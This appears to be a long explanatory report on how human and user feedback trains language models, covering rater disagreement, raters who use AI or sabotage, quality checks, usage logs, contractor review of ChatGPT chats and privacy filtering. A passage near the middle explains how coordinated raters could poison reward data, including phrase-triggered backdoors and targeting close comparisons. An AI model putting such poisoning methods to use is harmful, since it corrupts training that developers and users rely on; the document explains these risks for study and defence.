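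Somebody also has to decide how much weight each group gets. If all groups have equal weight, splitting one into two doubles its influence. Helping the worst-served group requires comparing satisfaction across groups, and choices between completions do not provide a common scale for this. *MPO* (2025) also describes training with several competing rewards as unstable and expensive.

#### Distributions over rewards

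Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each completion instead of a single score. The range would be narrow for a completion that everyone finds acceptable and wide for one that divides people.

They tested this on Bai and colleagues' mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Without being told which labels came from which task, the model identified responses on which the two aims conflicted. Penalizing responses with a wide range of scores made the reward model much less likely to favor responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

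But a wide range could come from conflicting values, different readings of the instructions or careless raters, and the range alone doesn't show which. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that pluralist methods are appropriate only where raters have real preferences, because otherwise the methods preserve noise as if it were a minority view. The developer also has to choose a rule for acting on the range, and a rule of avoiding every divisive completion would favor caution.

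#### Personalization

If no model is most people's favorite, each user could have one that fits their own preferences. In the joke example, people who like A would get A and people who like B would get B. Kirk and colleagues collected detailed profiles of their participants partly so that researchers could study this.

Personalization works best when the user is the only person affected. It cannot settle whether a model should help one user write something that harms another. Users may also want things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted models to seem more human, despite evidence that this can be harmful. A company that personalizes its models therefore still needs someone to set limits that apply to everyone.

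### Raters who apply a written specification

Some of these problems disappear if raters apply the company's rules instead of their own preferences. The company decides how the model should behave, publishes the rules and trains raters to follow them. A 60–40 split among raters would then suggest that the rules were unclear or that some raters had misapplied them.

There is a good case for relying on a published specification. Contractors hired through Upwork have no special right to decide how a model used by millions of people should behave, and averaging their opinions doesn't give them one. Anyone can read and criticize a published rule, while a reward model's trade-offs are hidden in its scores. A specification also provides a standard for judging a label wrong and correcting the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues note that when people disagree because they understand "helpful" differently,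 the remedy is to ask a better question rather than to personalize the model.

Written rules can also replace votes more directly. In Constitutional AI, a model applies the principles itself. In both cases, whoever writes the rules makes decisions that would otherwise have depended on the raters' preferences. With InstructGPT, the researchers decided whether helpfulness or harmlessness came first. Halpern and colleagues point out that drawing up a constitution also requires combining conflicting views, this time about the principles, and that someone must still use discretion when those principles conflict. Publishing the rules lets outsiders see these decisions but does not let them take part in making them.

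Authors can consult the public, but they must then choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Ouyang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who recommends looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. But people who agree on principles may still disagree about particular cases. In Kirk and colleagues' study, what people said they valued before using the models was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a response.

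Raters may also continue to apply the same rules differently. Ali and colleagues gave all participants the same definition of toxicity, and men and women still rated responses differently. A short definition in a survey is much less thorough than training with regular feedback, so the differences would probably be smaller among professional raters.

If the training succeeds, though, the labels no longer show whether people like the rules. Suppose the specification prohibits jokes about religion. Well-trained raters will choose the completion without the joke every time, and the data will look unanimous even if 60% of them would have preferred the one with it. To find out whether people accept the rule, the company has to survey people other than its raters.

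## Raters who rush, use AI or answer badly on purpose

A label is authentic if it comes from a person who read and judged the completions. It is accurate if it picks the better completion under the rating instructions. A rater who believes a confident falsehood gives an authentic but inaccurate label. Clicking at random produces inauthentic labels, about half of which are accurate.

Work done with AI can be better than work people do themselves. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), online workers summarized medical abstracts. The summaries that seemed to come from a chatbot kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the rest. They were also much more similar to one another.

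A company that uses AI feedback openly knows which labels came from a model and can check them against human ones. If raters secretly use a chatbot, the company pays human wages for AI labels, and those checks become less reliable. For example, if an AI judge agreed with real human labels 64% of the time, and 20% of the "human" labels secretly came from the same judge, its measured agreement would rise to about 71% without any improvement in the judge.

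### OpenAI's contractors

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on September 22, 2026, describes contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's responses, including some responses to real users' conversations. The article draws on internal documents and anonymous interviews with three contractors for OpenAI and a fourth who had worked for "various AI companies".

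| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Projects can include more than 10,000 contractors | An internal document |
| Reviewers, who check other contractors' work, may not use AI or AI detectors | An internal document; all three OpenAI contractors confirmed the ban on using AI |
| Contractors lost their jobs for using AI | Two contractors |
| A contractor used AI and lost the job | The contractor's own account and an apparent termination letter |
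| Contractors use AI "all the time" | One contractor |
| A rater chose at random or picked the worst completion on purpose | The fourth contractor, about their own work |

Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Its statement supports the claim that contractors are dismissed for using AI, but doesn't show how common AI use is. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), which reposted part of the article.

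The contractor who admitted to sabotage gave no figures either, and may never have worked on an OpenAI model.

### How many workers use AI

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the best-known early estimate of AI use among crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. A classifier trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries of those abstracts flagged between 33% and 46% of the 46 summaries, depending on the confidence threshold. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

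The follow-up study used the same task on Prolific. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) later ran a privacy survey on both platforms and looked for signs such as pasted text. The newest and largest estimate comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 volunteers, all weekly users, to records of their work on Prolific.

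| Study | Date of the work | Platform and task | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first study | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | About a third |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific, survey | Under 10% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, survey | Over 80% |
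| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific, all kinds of study | 1% |

The last figure covers 712,930 submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over the period. The earlier studies on Prolific used tasks that require writing, which chatbots do quickly, while Sehgal and colleagues counted everything their volunteers did. About 68% of the volunteers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but 5% of them produced 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate may be higher, because most volunteers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not collect. But it may be lower among Prolific workers in general, because many don't use ChatGPT every week.

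None of these studies measured preference labeling. A rater who wants to cheat on a simple comparison can click at random, which is faster than using a chatbot. Even so, 52.6% of the AI-assisted submissions in the largest study, or about 0.5% of all submissions, included AI help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer.

Raters are probably more tempted to use AI when they have to write reasons or rubrics. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often in studies that took longer and paid more, and expert rating work in 2026 often does both. Higher pay may not cause people to use AI, but this finding gives no reason to expect higher pay to stop them.

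### Working conditions

Paying per task rewards speed. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $1 for a summary that the researchers expected to take four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who got the summary from ChatGPT in one minute could earn $60 an hour. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but a time limit on each task can still push raters to rush.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes such pressures in the US, drawing on a 2025 survey of 160 data workers and interviews with 15 of them. More than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Eighty-seven percent regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for this time. Unpaid waiting gives workers good reason to rush through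 as many tasks as possible once work arrives.

The Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, have an interest in these results. In the union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), its president called on data workers to join the union's fight for better conditions. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The sample also includes content moderators and people who rate search results. The survey is good evidence that some workers feel rushed and unprepared, but it can't show how many labels were wrong as a result, because the researchers did not check any.

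Other conditions could also discourage careful work:

- **Unpaid training.** Workers in five countries told AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, mostly did not pay them for training and meetings. Reading a long set of guidelines carefully then costs the rater money.
- **Sudden endings.** A project that stops after two days, as Katya's did, leaves hardly enough time to learn a difficult task. Bianet describes even the best-paid specialists as expendable. Dismissal is also a weaker threat when the job may end next week anyway.
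- **Unclear standards.** The document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to tell raters why they suspect AI use, because this would help cheats hide it. But an honest rater who falls under suspicion can't find out what to change either.

### What quality controls catch and miss

#### Test items

A company can mix in comparisons whose answers it already knows. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a rater who clicks at random has a 5.5% chance of passing, while a careful rater who gets 90% of these comparisons right has a 93% chance. With 20 comparisons and a pass mark of 16, the chances are 0.6% and 96%, so a longer test separates the two better.

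Only fairly obvious comparisons have known answers, so the test reveals little about how a rater handles close ones. A rater who occasionally sabotages answers can also pass. If the careful rater deliberately reversed 10% of their choices, they would still pass the ten-item test 74% of the time. Xu and Malkin point out that language models can also answer typical attention checks, arguably better than people.

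#### Duplicate labels

Giving the same comparison to several raters shows who often disagrees with the others. If honest raters agree with each other 73% of the time, someone who clicks at random will agree with them 50% of the time, and someone who always reverses their own choice will agree 27% of the time. With 100 shared comparisons, each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to tell these raters apart. With 20 comparisons, the margin is about 20 points.

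Judging raters by how often they agree with each other can penalize a careful rater with unusual tastes. It can also reward cheating, because raters who all consult the same chatbot will agree more often than honest raters do. Each duplicate label also costs as much as a label on a new comparison, which is why OpenAI mostly did not collect duplicates for InstructGPT.

#### Reviewers

Reviewers on OpenAI's projects look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and work that took suspiciously little time. They have to judge the overall pattern, not a single clue. These checks work best on written reasons and corrections, since a click alone leaves no text to inspect.

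The ban on AI detectors makes sense. The instructions call the tools unreliable, and Veselovsky and colleagues found that one of them, GPTZero, recognized only six of ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT. False alarms are an even bigger problem when cheating is rare. If 1% of 10,000 submissions involved AI, a detector that flags 90% of AI-assisted work and 5% of honest work would flag 90 AI-assisted submissions and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

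Human reviewers may not do much better. Xu and Malkin cite research in which people were only slightly better than chance at recognizing AI-written text. One contractor told Cox that when reviewers ask in a chat channel whether an example is AI-generated, "usually the answer is yes", but agreement among colleagues doesn't prove that they are right.

Reviewers may have cheated too. A forum thread started by Infrapink quotes a news article about a worker called Bob (not his real name), who secretly used AI on tasks for Outlier and was then promoted to catch others doing the same. Bob checked random screenshots of workers' desktops, which would not reveal a chatbot used on a phone.

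Withholding payment is a weak safeguard if researchers don't detect the problem first. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, almost exactly the same rate as for other submissions. In studies whose instructions clearly banned AI, they paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions whose outcome was known.

#### Timing and pasted text

Reading two 300-word completions at 240 words a minute takes about two and a half minutes, so a choice after 15 seconds is suspicious. But a rater can get around a minimum time requirement by leaving the page open, and an expert may need only a few seconds to spot a fatal error. Checking for fast work will also miss many raters who use AI, since they tended to take longer on tasks in Sehgal and colleagues' data.

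Records of typing and pasting can help detect AI use in written work. Blocking the paste function makes cheating harder but also removes some of this evidence. When Veselovsky and colleagues blocked copying and pasting in their follow-up study and directly asked workers not to use AI, the estimated share of summaries written with AI fell from 27.6% to 15.8%. Only 11 of the 31 workers who showed the most reliable signs of AI use admitted to it.

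#### Identity checks

The person doing the work may not be the one the company screened. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade verified accounts on rating platforms, mainly Outlier. Workers in low-wage countries use these accounts to earn European or American rates, and often split the money with the owner. One worker in Kenya said the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half the earnings.

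Some account sellers are scammers. The reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it, so sellers' claims about what they have for sale deserve some doubt. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors accounts for suspicious behavior. One man who managed a team in Kenya complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts.

A person using a rented account may read every completion carefully, and the labels then reflect real judgments even though the company is wrong about who provided them. The harm is greater if the task required a qualification the renter lacks, such as the account owner's medical degree, or if one person runs several accounts. Duplicate labels from those accounts would look like agreement between independent raters.

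#### Records over time

Most of these checks work better when a company combines each rater's results across many tasks. Sehgal and colleagues recommend this because a small number of raters accounted for much of the AI use. Without the 21 heaviest users, the share of assisted submissions would have fallen from 1.0% to 0.4%. A platform that often replaces its raters has less history on each one.

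### How random answers change the labels

Consider a pair for which 73% of honest raters prefer completion A, and suppose that 5% of raters, each supplying as many labels as anyone else, choose at random. The share of labels for A becomes:

0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.7185, or about 72%

The gap between the two completions' scores shrinks from 0.99 to 0.94, but A still scores higher. With enough labels, random answers can't reverse a preference, because they pull every result towards 50% but not past it. To measure a close preference as precisely as before, the company would need about 11% more labels (1 / 0.95² ≈ 1.11).

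About half of the random answers match what the rater would have chosen after reading the completions, so only 2.5% of all labels change. The accuracy of Wu's reward model barely changed even when 10% of labels were randomly flipped.

If the same 5% of raters always pick the completion they think is worse, A's share falls to 70.7%, the same as if 10% of raters chose at random. A rater who deliberately picks the worse completion therefore distorts the result twice as much as one who chooses at random, but one such rater still has very little effect. The contractor who told 404 Media about choosing the worst completions wondered whether it made much difference, given the hundreds of other people rating. It probably didn't, unless many of them were doing the same.

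### Coordinated wrong answers

The result is different if the bad labels are all biased in the same direction. For example, 5% of raters might secretly agree to favor any completion that praises a certain brand, and judge everything else honestly.

| What 5% of raters do | Share for A, when 73% of honest raters prefer it | Share for praise of the brand, when honest raters are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
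| Judge honestly | 73% | 50% |
| Choose at random | 71.9% | 50% |
| Always pick the worse completion | 70.7% | 50% |
| Favor the brand | 73% | 52.5% |

The coordinated group does not distort ordinary comparisons, so a test of the reward model's overall accuracy would probably miss it. But a 52.5% win rate gives praise for the brand a 0.10 lead in score. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, reinforcement learning would ideally raise the frequency of that praise from 50% to 73%. Collecting more labels in the same way would not correct this bias.

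A group of raters can have much more influence if it chooses its own subjects, as it can when raters write the prompts. Suppose a project collects 100,000 labels, and the group uses all 5,000 of its own on questions about one brand. If 1% of the other 95,000 labels are also about that brand, the group supplies 5,000 of the 5,950 labels on it, or 84%.

Deliberately corrupting training data is called data poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker gives bad labels only when the prompt contains an unusual phrase, so that the trained model will behave normally until someone uses that phrase. Test items are unlikely to include the phrase. Attackers could also concentrate on close pairs, where Wu found that flipped labels do the most damage.

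The account traders in AlgorithmWatch's investigation wanted money, and the saboteur in Cox's article described acting alone. But someone who controls dozens of accounts could coordinate their labels, and raters who use the same chatbot coordinate theirs unintentionally. If 5% of raters let a chatbot choose, and it picks the more formal of two equally good completions 70% of the time, formal completions win 51% of comparisons. After reinforcement learning with the same penalty, that lead would raise the share of formal completions from 50% to about 60%.

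Assigning prompts to raters at random limits a group to about 5% of the labels on any subject, and capping the number of labels per person stops a few accounts from dominating a small dataset. However, random assignment also prevents raters from asking about the subjects they know best.

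## Users' prompts as material for raters and for training

Raters can write the prompts used to compare completions, and models can generate them, but a company with a popular product already has a huge number in its usage log, the stored record of prompts, completions and user actions. A chatbot's log might include whole conversations, the time of each message, and whether the user clicked thumbs-up or asked for a new answer.

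### Five uses of a logged conversation

Suppose a user pastes in an email to a landlord about a broken boiler and asks for a shorter version. The chatbot shortens it, and the user clicks thumbs-down. A company could use this record in at least five ways.

| Use | What the company does with the boiler request | Who or what judges the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for raters | Has a newer model write several short versions for a rater to compare | The rater |
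| Prompt for reinforcement learning | Has the model in training write a short version, and rewards it according to its score | A reward model or another automatic grader |
| User feedback | Treats the thumbs-down as a label on the original answer | The user |
| Example to imitate | Trains a later model to write the original answer, if someone thinks it is good enough | Whoever selects the examples |
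| Evaluation or filtering | Tests new models on the request, or checks whether other training data covers requests like it | Depends on the test |

Companies rarely specify which of these they mean. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", which could refer to anything in the table except evaluation and filtering. Another help page, for business customers who agree to share their data, is slightly more specific. It lists identifying usage patterns, measuring model quality, and informing future evaluation and training as uses of the data.

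The uses differ in who reads the text and what a model learns from it. A rater has to read the email to the landlord, but reinforcement learning can use it without anyone seeing it. The model then learns from its own new completions, so the landlord's name matters mainly if those completions repeat it. Imitation is riskier because it makes the logged answer more likely, including any names in it and any mistakes the older model made.

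Even prompts that a company uses only for evaluation can affect the product. For example, Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their supervised model by its scores on prompts they had kept out of training.

### Where InstructGPT's prompts came from

For InstructGPT, the researchers published the number of training prompts from each source.

| Training stage | Written by raters | Submitted by customers | Customers' share |
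|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

Customers supplied few of the prompts for fine-tuning because, at the start, hardly any suitable ones existed: people did not often send GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI therefore asked its contractors to write three kinds of prompt:

- any task they could think of, as long as the tasks varied
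- an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets labeled "positive" or "negative"
- tasks based on what people applying for access to the API had said they wanted to do with it

For the last kind, a separate contractor first turned the applications into vague descriptions to hide who had applied. Some "rater-written" prompts were therefore based on what prospective customers had written.

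The contractors also wrote fewer than 11,295 instructions, because one instruction with five worked examples could become five training prompts, each using a different example as the question and the other four as context.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on these prompts and released it as a beta in early 2021. OpenAI then used the instructions customers sent to this instruction-following model as prompts for later versions.

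Those customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people could try out OpenAI's models by hand. Every time a customer switched to an InstructGPT model, an alert popped up saying that OpenAI could use their prompts to train future models. OpenAI also announced this in its Slack channel for developers. The researchers chose the Playground over production API traffic, the requests that a customer's own software sends to the model, because it was easier to get informed consent there.

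InstructGPT learned from developers' ideas of what their users would want, unless the developers pasted in real messages from those users. A developer testing a travel app in the Playground types in what they think travelers will ask. Once the app is running, travelers' actual questions go through the production API, and the researchers left that data out of training.

### Filtering the customer prompts

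As one of several filters, Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening passage. This finds the duplicates when a customer puts the same page of instructions in front of hundreds of product names, but not when a customer asks for the same thing in different words.

They also capped the number of prompts from any one source at 200. The limit is per user in the paper's main text but "roughly 200 per organization" in the appendix. Under a per-user limit, an organization with ten users could supply 2,000 prompts. Under either limit, a single user could supply at most 0.6% of the prompts for reinforcement learning. The average customer supplied about six, which implies that roughly 5,000 customers contributed.

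The researchers did not test models on prompts from customers whose prompts they used for training. Otherwise, a model might have done well because it had already seen the same customer's template.

The researchers removed training prompts that contained personal information so that the models would not learn customers' private details. They do not describe applying this filter to the prompts they held out of training. Raters ranked completions for 14,399 of those held-out customer prompts, so the filter may have protected customers' privacy from the models better than from the raters.

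### What real prompts add

People paid to invent prompts tend to write different ones from people who need an answer. In InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, contractors' prompts had a median length of 324 tokens, and the answers written for them had a median of 18. Customers' prompts had a median of 67 tokens, with a median of 39 for the answers. Part of this gap comes from the worked examples that contractors had to include, but the requests probably also differed in kind, because customers mostly wanted new text.

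Raters classified about 57% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data as brainstorming or open-ended writing, and about 18% as classification or question answering. Public research datasets have the opposite emphasis, because a program can easily grade a classification or a short answer.

To see how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred the supervised model, trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts, to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the type of task matters, but weaker evidence for the value of *real* prompts, because contractors wrote 89% of the supervised model's prompts. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, which favored a model designed for them.

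Real prompts also leave gaps in the training data. InstructGPT offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers suspected that few training prompts contained false premises, and suggested having people deliberately write difficult prompts.

Models can also write prompts to fill such gaps. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company increasingly uses synthetic data, including prompts, particularly where other data is sparse or unbalanced. A synthetic prompt doesn't expose a user's private life unless the model bases the prompt on that user's life. Developers still have to know which kinds of prompts are missing, and usage logs can help them find out even if no model trains on the logs.

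### Guessing what the user meant

InstructGPT's raters had to guess what customers wanted, and they marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. Many prompts were short. Half of those used to train the reward model had 64 tokens or fewer, and a quarter had 20 or fewer (about 15 English words).

Suppose the whole prompt is "Write a toast for Sam," and raters are comparing a sentimental completion with a funny one. A rater who imagines a wedding will prefer the sentimental completion, and one who imagines a retirement party will prefer the funny one. Both have guessed the wrong occasion if the user wanted a toast for a funeral.

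When raters can skip unclear prompts, the skipped prompts produce no comparisons, so the reward model learns little about requests like them. Reinforcement learning can still use similar prompts, and the reward model then has to score the answers despite having little training data for them.

More context would help the rater guess what the user wanted. But the details that clarify a request, such as the user's job, health or family situation, often make the user easier to identify.

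### Project Lily

OpenAI now has contractors read and judge ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on September 14, 2026, describes hundreds of contractors working under that code name. The reporter, Joseph Cox, saw their instruction guides, internal chat channels, rating system and some of the real prompts, so the evidence for the basic process is strong.

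Each task has three stages:

1. The contractor reads a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. The contractor writes a summary of what the user seems to want.
3. The contractor rates and critiques a set of responses that ChatGPT generated.

When contractors write down what they think the user wanted, reviewers can check that guess. For example, if a contractor gives a wedding toast a low score because they thought Sam was retiring, a reviewer can spot the mistake, which they couldn't see from a preference label alone.

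Contractors sometimes get more context than InstructGPT's raters did. A "user memories summary" may appear above the prompt, describing what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live and other personal details. The summary can show that a question about chest pain comes from a medical student rather than a patient, but it also reveals things the user did not mention in that conversation.

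Under one guide, responses should be helpful, accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid describing itself as if it were human. Contractors can choose which tasks to take, so they may avoid long or unpleasant conversations, which would then receive fewer ratings.

A contractor may read a user's chat even if the user has done nothing suspicious. This work is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews of users who seem to be planning to hurt someone.

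Some users asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written, so they clearly did not expect contractors to read it. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably have no idea this happens.

OpenAI has disclosed the practice in general terms. On its help page about consumer data, OpenAI says authorized staff and outside service providers may access content for reasons that include improving its models, unless the user has opted out. It also mentions sending selected portions to service providers for "data annotation". According to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after the article came out.

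This may not be enough in Europe. Constantin cites a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must inform people before passing on their data. The duty depends on what the company itself knows about them, so it applies even if the recipient can't identify them. The case was not about ChatGPT, however.

In a proposed class action, two users also accuse OpenAI of misleading them about how private their conversations are (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The "millions" in the headline is their allegation, not an established count.

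Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does so for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers first. "Human review" is a broad term, so Anthropic's reviewers may or may not rate completions the way OpenAI's contractors do.

### Removing personal data

Removing a username from a conversation breaks its link to an account but does not change its text. In a 2025 leaflet, *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, OpenAI says it separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information before using them to improve models.

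A company can discard any prompt that contains personal information, as the InstructGPT researchers did, or mask the information and keep the rest of the prompt. Discarding is safer for the prompts it catches, but it removes many of the requests that matter most to people, such as letters, résumés and medical questions, which masking would keep.

OpenAI told Cox that it masks personal information with a version of a model called Privacy Filter before contractors see a conversation. Privacy Filter labels each token in a text as ordinary or as part of one of eight kinds of personal information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Software can then replace each passage of personal information with the name of its category. OpenAI's announcement of the model includes an example email signed by Maya Chen, with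 her name, email address and phone number masked.

The tests in the *OpenAI Privacy Filter Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026) mainly measure recall, the share of personal information that the filter catches.

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark, in six European languages | 98.0% |
| Made-up medical and legal questions | 79.5% |
| Personal details introduced by a clue, such as "This is my home landline number" | 86.3% |
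| Personal details with no clue | 58.4% |
| Phone numbers with no clue | 31.8% |
| Numbers written out as words | 67.4% |

Training the filter further on a small sample of the medical and legal questions raised its recall on them to 96.0%. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, so the contractors' prompts may be better protected than these figures for the public version suggest. Several of the tests were also meant to be hard, but people do ask ChatGPT medical and legal questions, and they often paste in a phone number without saying what it is.

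Even a filter that catches 98% of personal details will miss something in many long conversations. If a chat contains ten such details and the filter catches each one independently, the chance of catching all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The contractor would see at least one personal detail in almost one in five such chats.

The filter is less reliable when it depends on context from much earlier in a conversation. In one test, a user said early on that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number only much later. The filter missed the number more often as the gap grew. Recall was also lower in some languages, at 80% for Hausa and 86% for Arabic.

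Some identifying information falls outside the eight categories. Suppose a user writes that she is the only midwife on a small island, has just separated from her husband and is being treated for a drinking problem. She has given no name, number or address, but anyone who knows the island would recognize her. If a summary of her memories includes the region where she lives, even a stranger might be able to find her. OpenAI says that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends using it as one of several protections.

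The filter can also hide too much. In the email from Maya Chen, it masks a project's launch date, so a rater who saw only the masked text couldn't check whether a summary had the date right. Masking more text would protect users better but make more requests impossible to judge.

Project Lily's instructions require contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information. Escalation can keep the information out of later steps, but only after the contractor has read it.

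### Public conversation logs

Outsiders can't examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's logs, but researchers have published two large collections of conversations that show what such logs look like and that anyone can train on. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes one of them, WildChat, as a rich resource for fine-tuning models to follow instructions.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they explicitly agreed to the anonymous collection of their conversations. Users reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The dataset includes each user's country, state and a scrambled version of their IP address, which lets researchers link conversations without seeing the address itself.

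The other collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from Chatbot Arena and from a demonstration site for Vicuna, an early open chatbot. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) notes that visitors knew they were talking to language models, which is less than the explicit agreement that WildChat's users gave. The figures below come from *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) for WildChat and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

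| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1 million |
| In English | 46% | 78% |
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Models | Mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 25 models |

Neither dataset is a representative sample of how people use chatbots. Many visitors to Chatbot Arena came to test and compare models, so LMSYS-Chat-1M contains many deliberately difficult or explicit prompts. WildChat attracted people who wanted free access and did not mind sharing their conversations. These users may have kept their most private questions for another service. But Zhao and colleagues found a wider variety of potentially toxic requests in WildChat than in the other datasets they examined.

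WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ in subject matter too. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring both datasets, reports a cluster of requests for Midjourney prompts (descriptions for an image generator) in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat also contained more creative writing. A model trained on only one of these datasets would be suited to an odd mixture of tasks.

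Researchers often remove part of the data before they analyze it, which also affects what they find. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* kept only English conversations and excluded immediate refusals, explicit material and attempts to get around the model's safety training. These choices make sense for studying ordinary failures, but a company deciding what its raters should see might want the excluded conversations.

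A few heavy users can also dominate a log. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyzes private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and repeats the analysis on WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025. The researchers removed 3,099 IP addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations. The average of 218 conversations per address exceeds InstructGPT's cap of 200 prompts per user.

This left 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. The number of people may differ, because a whole office can share one address and someone who moves between home and work may have several. The later data contains huge spikes in daily traffic, and much of that traffic doesn't look like conversation. To avoid most of it, the researchers used only conversations from before September 2024.

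## Users' ratings and behaviour as training signals

Usage logs contain two kinds of user feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or a vote between two completions. Implicit feedback is behavior that developers interpret as a judgment, such as copying an answer, keeping a suggested edit or rephrasing a question.

Users have a large advantage over paid raters because they know what they wanted. But users choose when to respond, whereas raters judge the pairs the company sends them. Users also usually see only one completion, so their reaction doesn't show whether another would have been better.

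| Signal | Who judges | What they see | When the company gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | A rater following instructions | Two or more completions | For each task the rater completes |
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | The user | Usually one completion | When the user bothers to click |
| Arena vote | A visitor to the website | Two completions from unnamed models | When the visitor votes |
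| Accepting a code suggestion | The user | One suggestion | Every time the editor shows one |
| Follow-up message | The user | One completion | When the user complains, corrects or praises |

### Who gives feedback, and when

Users rarely give explicit feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share willing to do so at 1–3% and notes that these users often have extreme opinions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot received a heart.

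Implicit feedback is more plentiful, but it is hard to know what to make of a user who does nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying as their example. People copy an answer only if they like it and have some use for a copy:

P(copy) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user copies an answer they like)

Suppose that 80% of users like a factual answer and 80% like a friendly reply in a casual chat. If they copy half of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the chat replies they like, the copy rates are 40% and 4%. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad would score the factual answer far higher, although users like both equally. This is selection bias, because the kind of answer affects who gives feedback.

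The researchers' method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to predict whether the user likes an answer (probability p) and another to predict whether the user would act on it (probability t). When the user has not copied an answer, the two predictions give the chance that the user liked it anyway:

P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

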